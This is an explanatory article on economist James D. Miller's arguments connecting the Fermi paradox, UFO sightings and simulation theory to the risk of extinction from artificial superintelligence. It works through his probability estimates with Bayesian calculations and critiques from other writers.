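# James D. Miller on UFOs, aliens and their implications for AI risk

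## Miller's earlier work on the Fermi paradox and AI

James D. Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, argues that aliens, if any exist, bear on whether humanity survives artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. His Smith College faculty page, *James Miller*, lists his fields as law and economics, game theory and the economics of future technology. He wrote the book *Singularity Rising* (2012) and hosts the podcast Future Strategist.

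Miller is best known in this area for two recent ideas. In 2023 he argued that aliens watching Earth might stop a lethal AI, and in November 2025 he and Alexey Turchin, who also writes on existential risk, proposed sending other civilizations a radio warning about the AI that humans might build. Both ideas draw on older questions that Miller was already debating online in 2016, about why we see no sign of aliens and whether the cause of their absence still lies ahead of us.

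### The Fermi paradox and the great filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi, then working at the Los Alamos laboratory, asked his colleagues "Where are they?" He meant aliens. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the reasons to expect many alien civilizations and the lack of any accepted sign of one. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, writes the expectation as a product:

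expected number of observable civilizations = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Here N is the number of planets in the galaxy, p₁ the probability that a planet produces intelligent life, p₂ the probability that an intelligent species goes on to build an interstellar civilization, and p₃ the probability that we could detect that civilization from Earth now. N is in the hundreds of billions. If N is 200 billion and each probability is one in a thousand, the formula gives 200 detectable civilizations. Yet the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Where are they?* (2008), noted that nearly fifty years of searching with ever better telescopes had found nothing. So at least one of the probabilities must be much smaller than one in a thousand. It would be worrying if that were p₂, because p₂ concerns our future.

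The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "great filter" for whatever step or steps stop almost all matter from becoming a civilization that spreads through space. The filter may be behind us, if life or intelligence almost never arises, or ahead of us, if species like ours arise often but nearly always fail to spread.

Miller applied this reasoning in *Microbes on Venus May Herald Human Extinction* (2020), an article for the online magazine Quillette. Astronomers had just reported traces of phosphine, a molecule linked to microbes on Earth, in the atmosphere of Venus. If life had begun twice around one star, that would mean life begins easily, and the filter would more probably be at a later step, perhaps one we have not reached. Miller added that this bad news depends on life having begun separately on each planet. If an asteroid carried life from one planet to the other, or a spacecraft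 from Earth contaminated Venus, life might still have begun only once.

The argument also depends on aliens wanting to expand, and Miller gave several reasons why they would. Self-replicating machines would let them colonize with few resources, since a few robots could build billions of copies from the material of other star systems. The universe holds a limited stock of free energy (energy that can do useful work), so a civilization that waits loses some of it for good. Peaceful species would also want territory as protection against alien conquerors. Some people reply that advanced beings might prefer to stay at home in virtual reality, but Miller answered that someone could always destroy the server running it.

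In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord (2018) argue that there is little to explain, which weakens the case for a filter ahead of us. A large expected number of civilizations is compatible with a good chance of none. For example, if the galaxy is equally likely to hold 400 civilizations or zero, the expected number is 200, but an empty sky would not be surprising. After properly accounting for the scientific uncertainties, they find it not at all unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe, and they call pessimism about human survival based on the paradox unfounded. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the idea that intelligent life had to get through several very improbable evolutionary steps, a model on which it says the filter depends.

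Miller leans toward the opposite view. In a 2016 discussion, he said he hoped that Earth was rare, but that this would make us special, and "it seems far more likely that we are common." Much of his later pessimism depends on this view.

### Why an expanding AI is a poor candidate for the filter

If the filter lies ahead, AI seems an obvious candidate. Bailey (2023) raised this possibility for intelligence professionals concerned about global catastrophes in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that advanced AI might limit how long any technological civilization lasts, an idea discussed in Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024).

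The best-known version of the AI threat would not explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations. An unaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its makers or humanity want. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an ASI that turns all the matter it can reach, including us, into something worthless to us. It would kill its makers and then spread from star to star, so from a distance it would look much like any other expanding civilization. Hanson wrote in a parenthesis that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a user's post on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, expands on that remark. UFAI stands for unfriendly AI, an older term for unaligned AI. Miller holds the same view, except for an AI that spreads at the speed of light.

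Light from an expanding front gives warning only if it arrives well before the front does. A front moving at 99.9% of light speed would take about 100 years longer than light to cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, so even observers on the far side would have only a century's notice. Commenters under the post estimated that a civilization builds a superintelligence less than 200 years after becoming detectable. On these figures, nearly everyone who looks for such a front would see nothing until it was too late.

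But the speed of the front doesn't explain why we are here. Another commenter replied that if intelligent life were common and spread this way, the good planets would have been taken long ago, and most civilizations with empty skies would have arisen much earlier in the universe's history than ours did. Near-light expansion can explain why we don't see the machines, but only if we are either very early or very lucky.

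Another way to defend the AI filter is to suppose that the AI never spreads. In the LessWrong post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, Raiden (2016) suggested that most unaligned AIs might be unstable. Such an AI might have goals that contradict each other or change whenever it examines them. It could grow powerful enough to destroy its makers and then wreck itself before launching anything. The attendee who wrote up Miller's 2020 lecture similarly worried that an AI can be far smarter than its creators and still fail to foresee the effects of its own actions.

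Turchin objected in the same thread that a real solution has to work every time. Out of 100,000 such AIs, he argued, surely one would have released self-copying probes before it crashed, or left survivors who could build starships without it. Raiden answered that the failures need only be common enough to make our empty sky unsurprising. That is logically right, but as Sandberg and colleagues point out, a mechanism that destroyed 99% of civilizations would do little to resolve the paradox. It is also odd to imagine an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers but with no interest in the next star. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* raises this objection to a proposal by Martin Rees and Mario Livio that AI might not expand. Self-destroying AI remains a possible explanation, but it would have to fail in the same way almost everywhere.

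In the 2016 thread, Miller reasoned that many humans fear AI, so other species probably fear it too, and some of them would decline to build it. He therefore thought the filter was more likely to be something that most industrial species do and nobody fears. As an example, he imagined that building a radio destroys the planet through a quirk of physics that a species can't discover until after it has solved string theory. In the Venus article, he used the example of the atomic bomb. Its designers worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it wouldn't, but American physicists later badly underestimated the yield of a 1954 hydrogen bomb because they misjudged the role of lithium-7.

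Turchin preferred a different explanation, in which many known dangers arrive together and interact in ways too complex for any civilization to manage. Miller thought Turchin was probably right if such risks have destroyed fewer than 100 civilizations in our galaxy, but that the hidden trap was more likely if they have destroyed more than 10,000. He reasoned that at least one of so many civilizations would have had a single careful ruler with a thousand-year lifespan who could ban any technology that looked dangerous, so only a danger that didn't look dangerous could have destroyed it.

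### The 2020 lecture and the undetected probes

Miller presented the argument to an online audience on 17 August 2020. The fullest account is a blog post by one of the listeners, *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means* (2020), which Miller corrected before publication. Miller compared humanity to someone about to climb a mountain who believes everyone who tried before has died on the way.

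Several listeners doubted that anyone had shown that alien civilizations died out. They argued that people still find new animal species in Manhattan, so it seems early to rule out von Neumann probes (machines that travel between stars and copy themselves from local material) on the small bodies of our own solar system. They added that we couldn't detect a twin of Earth, with the same radio emissions, even at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. Miller replied that "the galaxy is older than it is big," meaning that even a few earlier civilizations would have had plenty of time to colonize all of it.

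This answers the twin Earth case, since the filter argument was never about quiet neighbors who stay at home. It is a much weaker answer to the probes. If earlier civilizations had time to reach every star, they had time to reach ours, so it matters how well anyone has searched. The blogger thought we had barely begun searching, and rewrote the analogy to reflect this. In the new version, the climber starts to notice boot tracks like his own. Near the summit he learns that many people have already crossed and that their descendants live in large villages on the other side, which he had never found. In the formula above, p₃ would then be the small number, and we could infer little about our chances from an empty-looking sky.

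Miller also suggested broadcasting as loudly as possible for a month to see whether anything happened. He considered extinction by aliens over the next few centuries less likely than extinction by bioterrorism or runaway AI.

### When two existential risks are better than one

By then Miller had published on how to weigh such dangers together. *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management* (Miller and Felton, 2017), in the journal *Futures*, uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Miller and Debbie Felton had earlier written together on game theory in Greek myth, according to Miller's CV. Miller's next paper, *When two existential risks are better than one*, came out online in October 2018 and in the journal *Foresight* in March 2019.

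The 2019 paper treats the great filter and unaligned AI as anti-correlated, meaning that the more likely one is, the less likely the other is. This again follows from the visibility argument. If the filter lies ahead, civilizations at our stage almost never produce an expanding AI, so an expanding AI probably won't kill us. If an expanding AI will kill us, civilizations at our stage do tend to produce them, and since we see none, few civilizations ever reached our stage, which puts the filter behind us.

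Miller built models in which we know that at most one of the two dangers threatens us but receive evidence for both. He concluded that humanity should "possibly" be more optimistic with convincing evidence for both than with convincing evidence for only one. Similarly, a patient who tests positive for two diseases that cannot occur together has reason to doubt the test results.

An illustration, with numbers that are not Miller's, suggests that the conclusion doesn't follow from the anti-correlation alone. It starts with a 25% chance that unaligned AI will destroy us, a 25% chance that a filter ahead will, and a 50% chance of neither. A warning about AI then arrives that is nine times as likely if the AI peril is real as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 9). Bayes' rule multiplies the 25 for AI by nine, which gives 225 for AI, 25 for the filter and 50 for neither, so the chance of neither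 falls to about 17% (50 out of 300). A second, independent warning of the same strength, about the filter, multiplies the filter's 25 by nine as well.

| | Unaligned AI | Filter ahead | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| After a warning about AI | 75% | 8% | 17% |
| After a second, independent warning about the filter | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The second warning is good news about AI, which falls from 75% to 45%. It is bad news about survival.

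Miller's optimistic result needs a further assumption, and a shared faulty source would be enough. If both warnings come from a source that would have given them whether or not the perils were real, they carry no information, and the probability that neither peril is real returns to 50%. Even doubt about the source can be enough. Suppose a working source gives a warning 90% of the time when the peril is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, while a broken one always gives both warnings. If there is a 10% chance that the source is broken, the probability that neither peril is real is about 26% after the first warning and about 38% after the second. With these error rates, the second warning raises that probability once the chance of a broken source passes roughly 1.2%.

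The perils might also differ in how deadly they are. Suppose a filter ahead would certainly kill us, but humanity would have a 40% chance of surviving the AI peril. If the warnings are again independent, a warning about the filter alone leaves a 20% chance of survival. Adding the warning about AI raises it to 28%, because some of the probability moves to the danger we might escape. If we start with the warning about AI, however, adding the one about the filter lowers the chance of survival from 47% to 28%.

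Much depends on whether the case for the filter and the case for lethal AI could be wrong for the same reason. The blogger at the 2020 lecture suggested that big-picture arguments about the singularity and the Fermi paradox tend to end in conclusions that resemble religious prophecy or horror fiction, which may reflect the human mind more than the future. The blogger had few such concerns about Miller's arguments. If that habit of mind produced both warnings, hearing both should make us somewhat less worried. The objection from Sandberg and colleagues removes the filter warning for a reason unrelated to AI, so it doesn't make AI less worrying, and the AI peril in the illustration stays at 75%.

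## Miller's argument that watching aliens might stop a lethal AI

In his papers on the Fermi paradox, Miller mostly asked why aliens are absent, but in 2023 he considered what would follow if some were already here. He makes the argument in a few sentences near the end of *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay he wrote for an AI risk contest held by Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker.

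Miller "cautiously" estimated humanity's chance of surviving ASI at 10 to 40%. He mainly hoped that unaligned ASIs would find it useful to keep us alive. If several exist at once, each may fear that it will someday be the weak one, so killing humans for their property would set a bad precedent. Sparing us would also use only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources. Robin Hanson discussed this idea with Miller on a podcast in April 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about ASI, expects instead that twenty superintelligences would cooperate and leave humanity out. Aliens offer another route to survival that could work even if Yudkowsky is right.

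### From Navy sightings to a possible rescue

In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* Miller wrote that some of the UFOs (unidentified objects in the sky) observed by the US Navy "may indeed be of extraterrestrial origin." He did not say that they probably are, and his argument needs only a modest chance that there are near aliens, his term for advanced aliens or their machines on or around Earth now.

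Miller concluded that aliens watching us seem to prefer the universe roughly as it is. Anyone who can reach Earth from another star could presumably build on a huge scale, yet we see no Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures around stars that capture most of their energy. A paperclip-maximizing AI would consume the galaxy, so these aliens might stop us from building one. Miller added that we can "optimistically envision" them doing this without wiping us out.

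What the aliens haven't built is weak evidence of what they would forbid. A landowner who leaves his own fields wild may not care what the neighbors do with theirs. The visitors could also be old probes instructed only to observe, or have arrived too recently to have built anything we would notice.

Some explanations for the missing Dyson spheres give the aliens a motive to intervene. According to *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future*, someone at Miller's 2020 lecture asked about the estivation hypothesis, the idea that advanced civilizations lie dormant until the universe is colder, when the same energy will allow more computation. Such a civilization would leave the stars alone for now but would have good reason to stop anyone else from using up the matter it was saving.

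Miller's earlier visibility argument also helps him here, although he didn't use it this way. If aliens are near Earth, intelligence has arisen at least twice in our galaxy, and probably more often. Some of those species might have built an expanding AI, yet no such AI has reached us. One explanation is that someone stops them. But we would also see an empty sky if the aliens destroyed every species that came close to building such an AI. So the argument supports the idea that the aliens would intervene, but it doesn't make them more likely to spare us.

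### The 2.5% calculation

Miller put numbers on the argument, which he described as pessimistic. He gave a 10% chance that near aliens exist, a 50% chance that they would stop us from creating an ASI that exterminates us, and a 50% chance that they would do it by means short of our extinction:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025

Humanity would then have at least a 2.5% chance of avoiding extermination "by this path alone." Miller also described this as setting an upper limit on the probability of doom from ASI, which is 97.5% on these figures.

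The 2.5 percentage points are a quarter of the low end of Miller's overall estimate and a sixteenth of the high end. Aliens can rescue us only in cases where the AI would otherwise have killed us, so if s is our chance of surviving without aliens, the chance with them is s + 0.025 × (1 − s). This raises a 40% chance of survival only to 41.5%, but it more than triples a 1% chance, to about 3.5%. The argument therefore matters most to people who are nearly certain that ASI will kill us.

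The result is proportional to the chance that near aliens exist:

| Chance of near aliens | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 10% (Miller) | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.025% |

Miller's "at least" is justified only if 10% is a low estimate. Yudkowsky would put it far lower. *Point by point reply to Yudkowsky on UFOs* quotes and disputes his statement that his model of the world "confidently says no to alien UFOs." If the estimate were 1 in 1,000, the cap on the probability of doom would rise to 99.975%, which is high enough to allow even very pessimistic views.

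### Aliens who act too early

The 2.5% includes what we gain if the aliens spare us, but not what we might lose if they don't. That omission doesn't matter if they act only against an AI that would have killed us anyway. But a safe ASI project and a deadly one could look the same from outside until the system is running, and by then it might be too strong to stop. The aliens might therefore destroy us before anyone knows whether our AI is safe. Miller himself warned that powerful aliens "might not look favorably upon us" for putting all life in the observable universe at risk.

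The cost of this is easy to work out from Miller's numbers, although the calculation is not his. There is a 2.5% chance that aliens intervene and spare us, and a 2.5% chance that they intervene and kill us. The first helps only if we would otherwise have died, so it adds 0.025 × (1 − s) to our chance of survival. The second hurts only if we would otherwise have lived, so it subtracts 0.025 × s. The net change is

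0.025 × (1 − s) − 0.025 × s = 0.025 × (1 − 2s)

This is a gain only if s is below one half.

| Survival without aliens (s) | Change if aliens act only against a lethal AI | Change if the lethal half of interventions comes early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.25 points | +2.0 points |
| 40% | +1.5 points | +0.5 points |
| 50% | +1.25 points | 0 |
| 90% | +0.25 points | −2.0 points |

Miller's estimates of our chance of getting through safely are all below 50%, so on his own views nearby aliens still improve it, though at the top of his range they add only half a percentage point. For someone who puts that chance at 90%, nearby aliens would lower it by adding another way to die.

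The threshold is one half only because Miller gave the aliens a 50% chance of sparing us. If that chance is q, and the timing of an intervention doesn't depend on whether our AI is safe, the net change is 0.05 × (q − s). The aliens help if they are more likely to spare us than our own AI is. If they would spare only one species in five, anyone who puts s above 20% should expect them to make things worse. We have no evidence about q. Even if the aliens spared us, a permanent ban on ASI would deny us the benefits of a safe one.

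Miller has remained a pessimist. *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, a later personal statement, explains how his expectations about AI affected his treatment after a stroke at 57. Doctors disagreed about whether he should have radiation, which had no immediate benefit and might fail. He leaned toward doing nothing, because advanced AI might soon kill everyone, and if it didn't, it might bring much safer treatments within a few years. He wrote that creating AI significantly smarter than us before learning to align it "would probably lead to humanity's extinction." That suggests a chance of survival below one half, at least if nobody solves alignment first, but he gave no new number and did not mention aliens.

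### Simulators as observers

Besides aliens, Miller's 2023 essay also considers another kind of observer, whoever might be running our world as a computer simulation. The idea goes back to *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), which argues that at least one of three things is true: species like ours very probably go extinct before reaching a much more advanced "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations almost never run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

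In Miller's version, if ASI is about to arrive, we may be living through the most important period in the history of the universe, which seems an odd coincidence. It would be less odd if someone were simulating this period many times. In Miller's hopeful case, humans build an aligned ASI and then run many simulations of their triumph. Most people who seem to live just before ASI are then inside one of those simulations, so we should be more confident that we will succeed. In his grim case, alignment is nearly impossible and biological life almost always ends up creating some kind of paperclip maximizer. Those AIs simulate the run-up to ASI on many worlds to learn what rivals they may meet in space. If we are in one of these simulations, Miller wrote, "our fate appears sealed."

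The simulators' existence would be evidence about how situations like ours usually turn out, but the simulators do not rescue or doom us as watching aliens might. We can't use the coincidence to work out which case we are in, because in both we would expect to find ourselves just before ASI. Miller gave no probability for either.

Two years later he came down on the grim side. In *Our Reality* (2025), Miller and Turchin argued that our universe is "probably" a simulation that a paperclip maximizer created. Their case has four steps:

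1. We are likely to create a paperclip maximizer.
2. Humans are a fairly typical technological species, so others often create one too.
3. Almost any such AI would devote significant resources to working out what other superintelligences it will meet, because this would help it decide how much to spend on weapons and whom to trade with.
4. We are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most observers like us.

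The AI would simulate biological species because evolved minds come in far fewer kinds than possible ASIs, and because simulating a rival ASI directly could be dangerous. Miller and Turchin also tried to rule out the hopeful case by pointing to how much suffering our world contains. Many people would refuse to put such suffering into a simulation of their ancestors, but it would not bother a paperclip maximizer. They thought the theory also explains why we are racing toward dangerous AI. Wise species would build only aligned ASIs, which vary less, so the simulator would need fewer runs to sample them.

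Some of this evidence is too flexible to support the theory much. The authors cite both the complexity of our world, since an accurate model would need it, and the simplicity of its physical laws, since simple laws take little computation. They admit that the second point conflicts with the first. They also list ways the theory could fail. For example, an efficient simulation might contain no conscious observers, or intelligent life might be so rare that a paperclip maximizer expects never to meet a rival and has no reason to run simulations.

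A commenter under the post raised a more damaging objection, that an aligned ASI expanding through space would also want to know whom it might meet. If both kinds of AI run these simulations, being inside one tells us little about whether species like ours usually solve alignment.

The 2025 theory also conflicts with the hope of a rescue. Miller and Turchin wrote that "we're worth simulating only if we're unconstrained by aliens," and they argued in the theory's favor that it explains why no aliens have told us not to build a paperclip maximizer. So if the theory is true, there are no aliens nearby to save us. Someone who gives the theory even odds and applies Miller's 10% only to an unsimulated world should cut the 2.5% to 1.25%. A rescue inside the simulation might not help either, since Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation will end or reset if humans do something that means they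 never create an ASI.

The aliens' silence weakens the rescue argument even if we are not in a simulation. Warning us would be an easy way to intervene, and nobody has received a warning. If, for illustration, nearby aliens willing to intervene would have had a 50% chance of warning us by now, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of rescue from 2.5% to about 1.3%. If they would have had a 90% chance, it falls to about 0.3%. Miller may already have allowed for the silence in his own 50% estimate, and the aliens might prefer to wait until a dangerous AI is close or to sabotage it without telling us. Still, the closer we get to ASI without hearing from anyone, the less likely it seems that nearby aliens intend to stop us peacefully.

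In July 2025 Miller and Turchin wrote an open letter to the supposed simulator, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*. They admit that their confidence in the theory is "less than total," and ask the AI to keep the simulation running and to make humans smarter. They try to show that we could be useful to the AI rather than appeal to its morals, since they assume it has none that would help us. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that played the board game Go better than any human. Researchers found that adding one or two meaningless stones to the board could make it blunder. A paperclip maximizer might have similar blind spots, and minds very different from its own might notice them.

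Another of their reasons is that others might judge the paperclip maximizer by how it treats us. It might itself be in a simulation, and whoever runs that simulation might be watching. It might also someday meet an aligned ASI that protects the species that built it, and that ASI might be warier of an AI that had exterminated the humans it simulated.

A commenter pointed out that the simulator could grant such requests only where doing so would not affect history. It wants to know what would happen on a real planet, where nobody steps in to make people smarter, and changing history would spoil that result.

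## How probable it is that aliens are near Earth

Miller regarded his 10% estimate of the chance that aliens are near Earth as pessimistic. Whether it is low depends on how likely nearby aliens would seem without UFO reports, and on how much those reports should change that estimate.

### What a 10% estimate requires

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

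The Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the evidence is if aliens are near Earth than if they are not. Someone who starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000 (odds of 1 to 999) needs a Bayes factor of 999 ÷ 9 = 111 to reach 10% (odds of 1 to 9). Someone who starts at 1 in a million needs a factor of about 111,000.

Factors this large are possible only if the evidence would be very unlikely without aliens nearby. Even if nearby aliens were certain to cause the sightings we have, a factor of 111 requires that the sightings had less than a 1% chance of happening if there were none.

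Sandberg (2021), in *UFOs*, started with a prior probability of 1 in a billion, because he thinks intelligent life is very rare and would probably have spread visibly if it existed. He gave the military footage a Bayes factor of 2 at best, since blurry lights fit many other explanations equally well. This raises the probability to at most 1 in 500 million.

In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (2023), Magnus Vinding, who writes on ethics and the long-term future, started from a prior of about 1% that aliens are near Earth. He multiplied a 10% chance that some alien civilization could have reached us by now by a 10% chance that such a civilization would be here. He estimated that, if aliens are here, there is a 10% chance that they would leave no trace, a 30% chance that we would see them occasionally, and a 60% chance that they would be obvious. He put the chance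 of occasional, truly unusual sightings without aliens at 1.5%, so such sightings have a Bayes factor of 30 ÷ 1.5 = 20 in favor of aliens.

| Chance before the sightings | Bayes factor needed for 10% | Chance after a factor of 20 | Chance after a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (Vinding) | 11 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in a million | 111,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
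| 1 in a billion (Sandberg) | 111 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 million |

Sandberg and Vinding disagree mainly about the starting probability, where they differ by a factor of 10 million. They differ only by a factor of 10 on how strong the evidence is. Vinding accepts that someone could reasonably start with a probability a few orders of magnitude lower than his, and anyone who does will find Miller's 10% far too high.

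Even Vinding's estimate of the chance that aliens are near Earth reaches 10% only if some sightings really are unusual. If none are, it falls to about 0.1%. Someone who adopts his figures must be about 59% sure that some sightings are truly unusual to put the overall chance at 10%.

### The case for aliens who hide

Anyone who thinks aliens are here has to explain why the rest of the sky shows no sign of life. In *UFOs – What The Hell?* (2021), Robin Hanson supposed that life arose on a planet he called Eden, through an event that happens about once per million galaxies. He also supposed that a rock from Eden carried life to the cluster where the Sun was forming among thousands of other stars. In this scenario, a civilization arose around one of those stars millions of years before ours. We could have neighbors even if life is extremely rare elsewhere. To explain why the galaxy looks untouched,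 Hanson supposed that this civilization enforces a rule against large visible changes, such as taking planets and stars apart.

On his account, the aliens want us to obey the rule too, but are reluctant to kill or conquer us. They try to win our deference as high-status animals do in a group, by staying close and looking impressive without being hostile. They don't talk to us because we would ask questions, and many of us would hate the answers.

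Hanson gave at least a 10% chance to each of four steps: life came to the Sun's cluster from elsewhere, a sibling star produced a long-lived civilization first, that civilization banned expansion and came here to enforce the ban, and it lets us glimpse its presence. The first three steps together give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that such aliens are here, and all four give at least a 1 in 10,000 chance that they are here and behave as UFOs seem to. He was arguing only that the idea isn't crazy. In 2021 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan $10 against $10,000, plus interest, that Caplan would someday accept that aliens had visited. Caplan wrote on Econlib that Hanson himself doubted they were visiting now.

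Hanson's account would suit Miller well, because a paperclip maximizer would break the aliens' rule against expansion, and they would prefer to stop it without killing us.

Vinding thinks the most likely motive for aliens to be near Earth is to gather information. A civilization that expects to meet others in deep space would want to know how they tend to develop, and watching life evolve on Earth would help. Miller and Turchin attribute the same motive to the AI that they think is simulating us. Interfering would spoil what the aliens are studying, so Vinding expects them to stay mostly out of sight. He thinks they might still prevent us from destroying ourselves, because they would probably learn more from us if we survived.

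In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis* (*European Journal for Philosophy of Science*, 2025), William Lane argues that academics should drop their taboo on the idea that aliens are active on Earth. He reasons that survival and resources would help almost any rational agent achieve its goals, so aliens would aim to remove threats and gather information. Self-copying probes traveling at 1% of the speed of light could spread from the center of the galaxy to its edge in about five million years. They would watch each inhabited planet in secret and end its civilization only when the danger it posed exceeded the value of what they were learning. That would explain why we are still alive, since aliens who cared only about safety would have destroyed us long ago.

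The aliens Lane describes are much worse news for Miller than the ones Hanson describes. Lane suggests that superintelligent AI may be the most threatening technology of all, so the watchers might decide to act just as we get close to building it. He allows that they could remove the threat without exterminating us, but they would have little reason to take the trouble.

### What US investigators have found

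The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) investigates unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the official US term for UFOs. Roll Call (2024) reported that AARO's historical review found no confirmed sighting of extraterrestrial technology. In July 2026 AARO released its *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, which covers the year to May 2025. AARO closed 370 cases in that year and attributed all of them to ordinary causes, such as balloons, birds, satellites, drones and, in one case, a person wearing a jet pack. It also said there was no evidence that the government or any private body had ever captured material from a UAP.

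AARO received 319 new reports during the period. It archived 191 of them because it had too little data to judge whether anything unusual had happened, and sent nine to other specialists for further analysis. Some witnesses near sensitive sites described objects that seemed to outperform any known technology, but their reports included no technical data.

In May 2026 the Pentagon began publishing UAP files online. It released a sixth batch on September 18, according to CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026). The videos and reports in AARO's *Presidential UAP Transparency Initiative* are all unresolved cases, meaning the government can't determine what they show, often because it lacks data. The astronomer Kelsey Johnson, quoted in the University of Virginia's *Are we alone?*, saw no credible evidence of aliens in the 2026 files.

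Lane argues that even if we explain most sightings, we learn nothing about the rest. If 95% of the balls drawn from a bin are white and we can't see the others, we can infer that those are white too only if colored balls are no harder to see. He thinks UAP reports are too varied for that inference, because all they have in common is that someone couldn't identify what they saw.

AARO's progress is evidence against Miller's view. During the year it began using three-dimensional modeling to recognize sunlight glinting off satellites, and this explained 238 cases. AARO resolved only 114 of the year's new reports by any method, so at least 124 of the 238 must have come from the backlog of older ones. A better tool thus found ordinary explanations for many unexplained cases, which is what we would expect if most of the remaining cases are ordinary too, though a few could still be exceptions.

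Lane's main candidate for an exception dates from November 2004, when the aircraft carrier Nimitz was on a training exercise in the Pacific. Radar operators on an accompanying ship reported objects dropping from 28,000 feet to sea level in 0.78 seconds. Four Navy fliers in two jets then saw a smooth, white, wingless object, 40 to 50 feet long, darting about above a patch of churning water before it shot out of sight. Another crew recorded an infrared video. Lane says that the skeptics' explanation improbably requires a radar fault, a submarine and a distant aircraft all at once.

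The combination is less improbable given that Nimitz is famous because it is so hard to explain. Among thousands of sightings, a few will involve several errors at once. The Navy has not published the radar data. The reported drop implies an average speed of about 11 kilometers per second, over thirty times the speed of sound. A solid object moving that fast through dense air should cause a violent shock wave, but Lane's account mentions none. A faulty radar reading seems more likely, although it wouldn't explain what the aircrews saw.

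Lane also argues that secret human technology becomes a worse explanation as the years pass, because secrets come out. In his example, a sighting must be either secret technology (99%) or aliens (1%), and the chance that the technology has become public rises steadily to 100% over 30 years. After 20 years without disclosure, he puts the chance of aliens at 67%. He gets this figure by mistakenly cutting the 99% to 33% and assigning the remaining 67% to aliens. Twenty years without disclosure is three times as likely if the sighting was aliens than if it was secret technology, so the odds of aliens rise from 1:99 to 3:99, which is a probability of about 3%.

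### Why glimpses of alien craft would be strange

Yudkowsky argues that advanced visitors would be either undetectable or unmistakable. If they wanted to hide, they could watch us with bacteria-sized robots and wouldn't need large craft. If they wanted to help us and didn't mind being seen, people would no longer be dying of cancer. If they wanted neither to help nor to hide, they would already have taken the solar system apart for matter and energy.

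Vinding replies that these three cases leave out mixed motives. Aliens might usually hide but occasionally show themselves to test our reactions, get us used to them, or interfere with nuclear weapons. He also points out that we wouldn't exist if visitors had dismantled the solar system, so any aliens who are here must be quieter. This is true, but ruling out destructive aliens only makes quiet ones a larger share of the possible visitors. It doesn't make quiet aliens more likely relative to no aliens at all.

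The blogger dynomight, in *I still think it's very unlikely we're observing alien aircraft* (2023), agrees with Vinding that aliens near Earth are fairly plausible before we look at the evidence, and finds some of the sightings hard to explain. But the videos are grainy, the objects stay far away, and people who describe captured craft have always heard about them from someone else. No local government anywhere has posted photographs of one. Each weak report may slightly favor aliens, but the absence of stronger evidence, which dynomight calls "billions of guns that failed to smoke," counts against them.

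Hanson's story answers this, since his aliens deliberately limit us to brief glimpses. Another answer is that someone who hides well will fail only narrowly, just as a punctual person, when late, is usually late by only a minute or two. Either could explain the distant objects and poor videos, but they explain wreckage and leaked documents less well, because those would be in human hands. Aliens who wanted to keep those ambiguous would have to control what people do with them, or rely on governments to keep the secret for decades. Sandberg adds that calling the aliens stealthy doesn't make them more likely, because weak evidence would then fit their presence no better than their absence.

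A commenter on *Background on UFOs, Disclosure, and Rationality*, a LessWrong post, objected that any aliens able to cross interstellar space would have had time to develop superintelligence, and so could easily avoid being glimpsed. The commenter argued that megastructures around other stars would be hard to hide, so we should expect to see those before we see alien craft, yet we see none. Another commenter replied that advanced computers might be cold and dark and have little use for starlight. That would explain why we see no megastructures, but not why we would see craft.

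Lane answers that everyone makes mistakes, including AIs, because any mind that has to decide quickly needs shortcuts that sometimes fail. That is reasonable, but it weakens Miller's argument, because aliens who can't keep their craft away from Navy cameras may also fail to notice or stop a superintelligence. This problem doesn't arise if the aliens let themselves be seen on purpose, but that explanation requires a more specific motive.

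### How far anyone can predict alien motives

Much of the disagreement is about how likely aliens would be to behave this way if they were here. Hanson reasons that we often can't explain what human societies do, so we shouldn't be confident about what an alien one would do, and 10% is a fair guess for such odd behavior. A critic answered that our ignorance should lower the estimate, because if aliens might have any of an enormous range of goals, each particular pattern of behavior should get a very small share of the probability, even if we can think of a story that explains it.

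Vinding puts the chance that aliens near Earth would be occasionally visible at 30%, so unusual sightings raise his probability that aliens are near from 1% to 17%. If the chance of visibility were only 1.5%, the same as the chance of such sightings without aliens, the probability would stay at 1%. If it were 0.1%, the sightings would lower the probability to about 0.07%.

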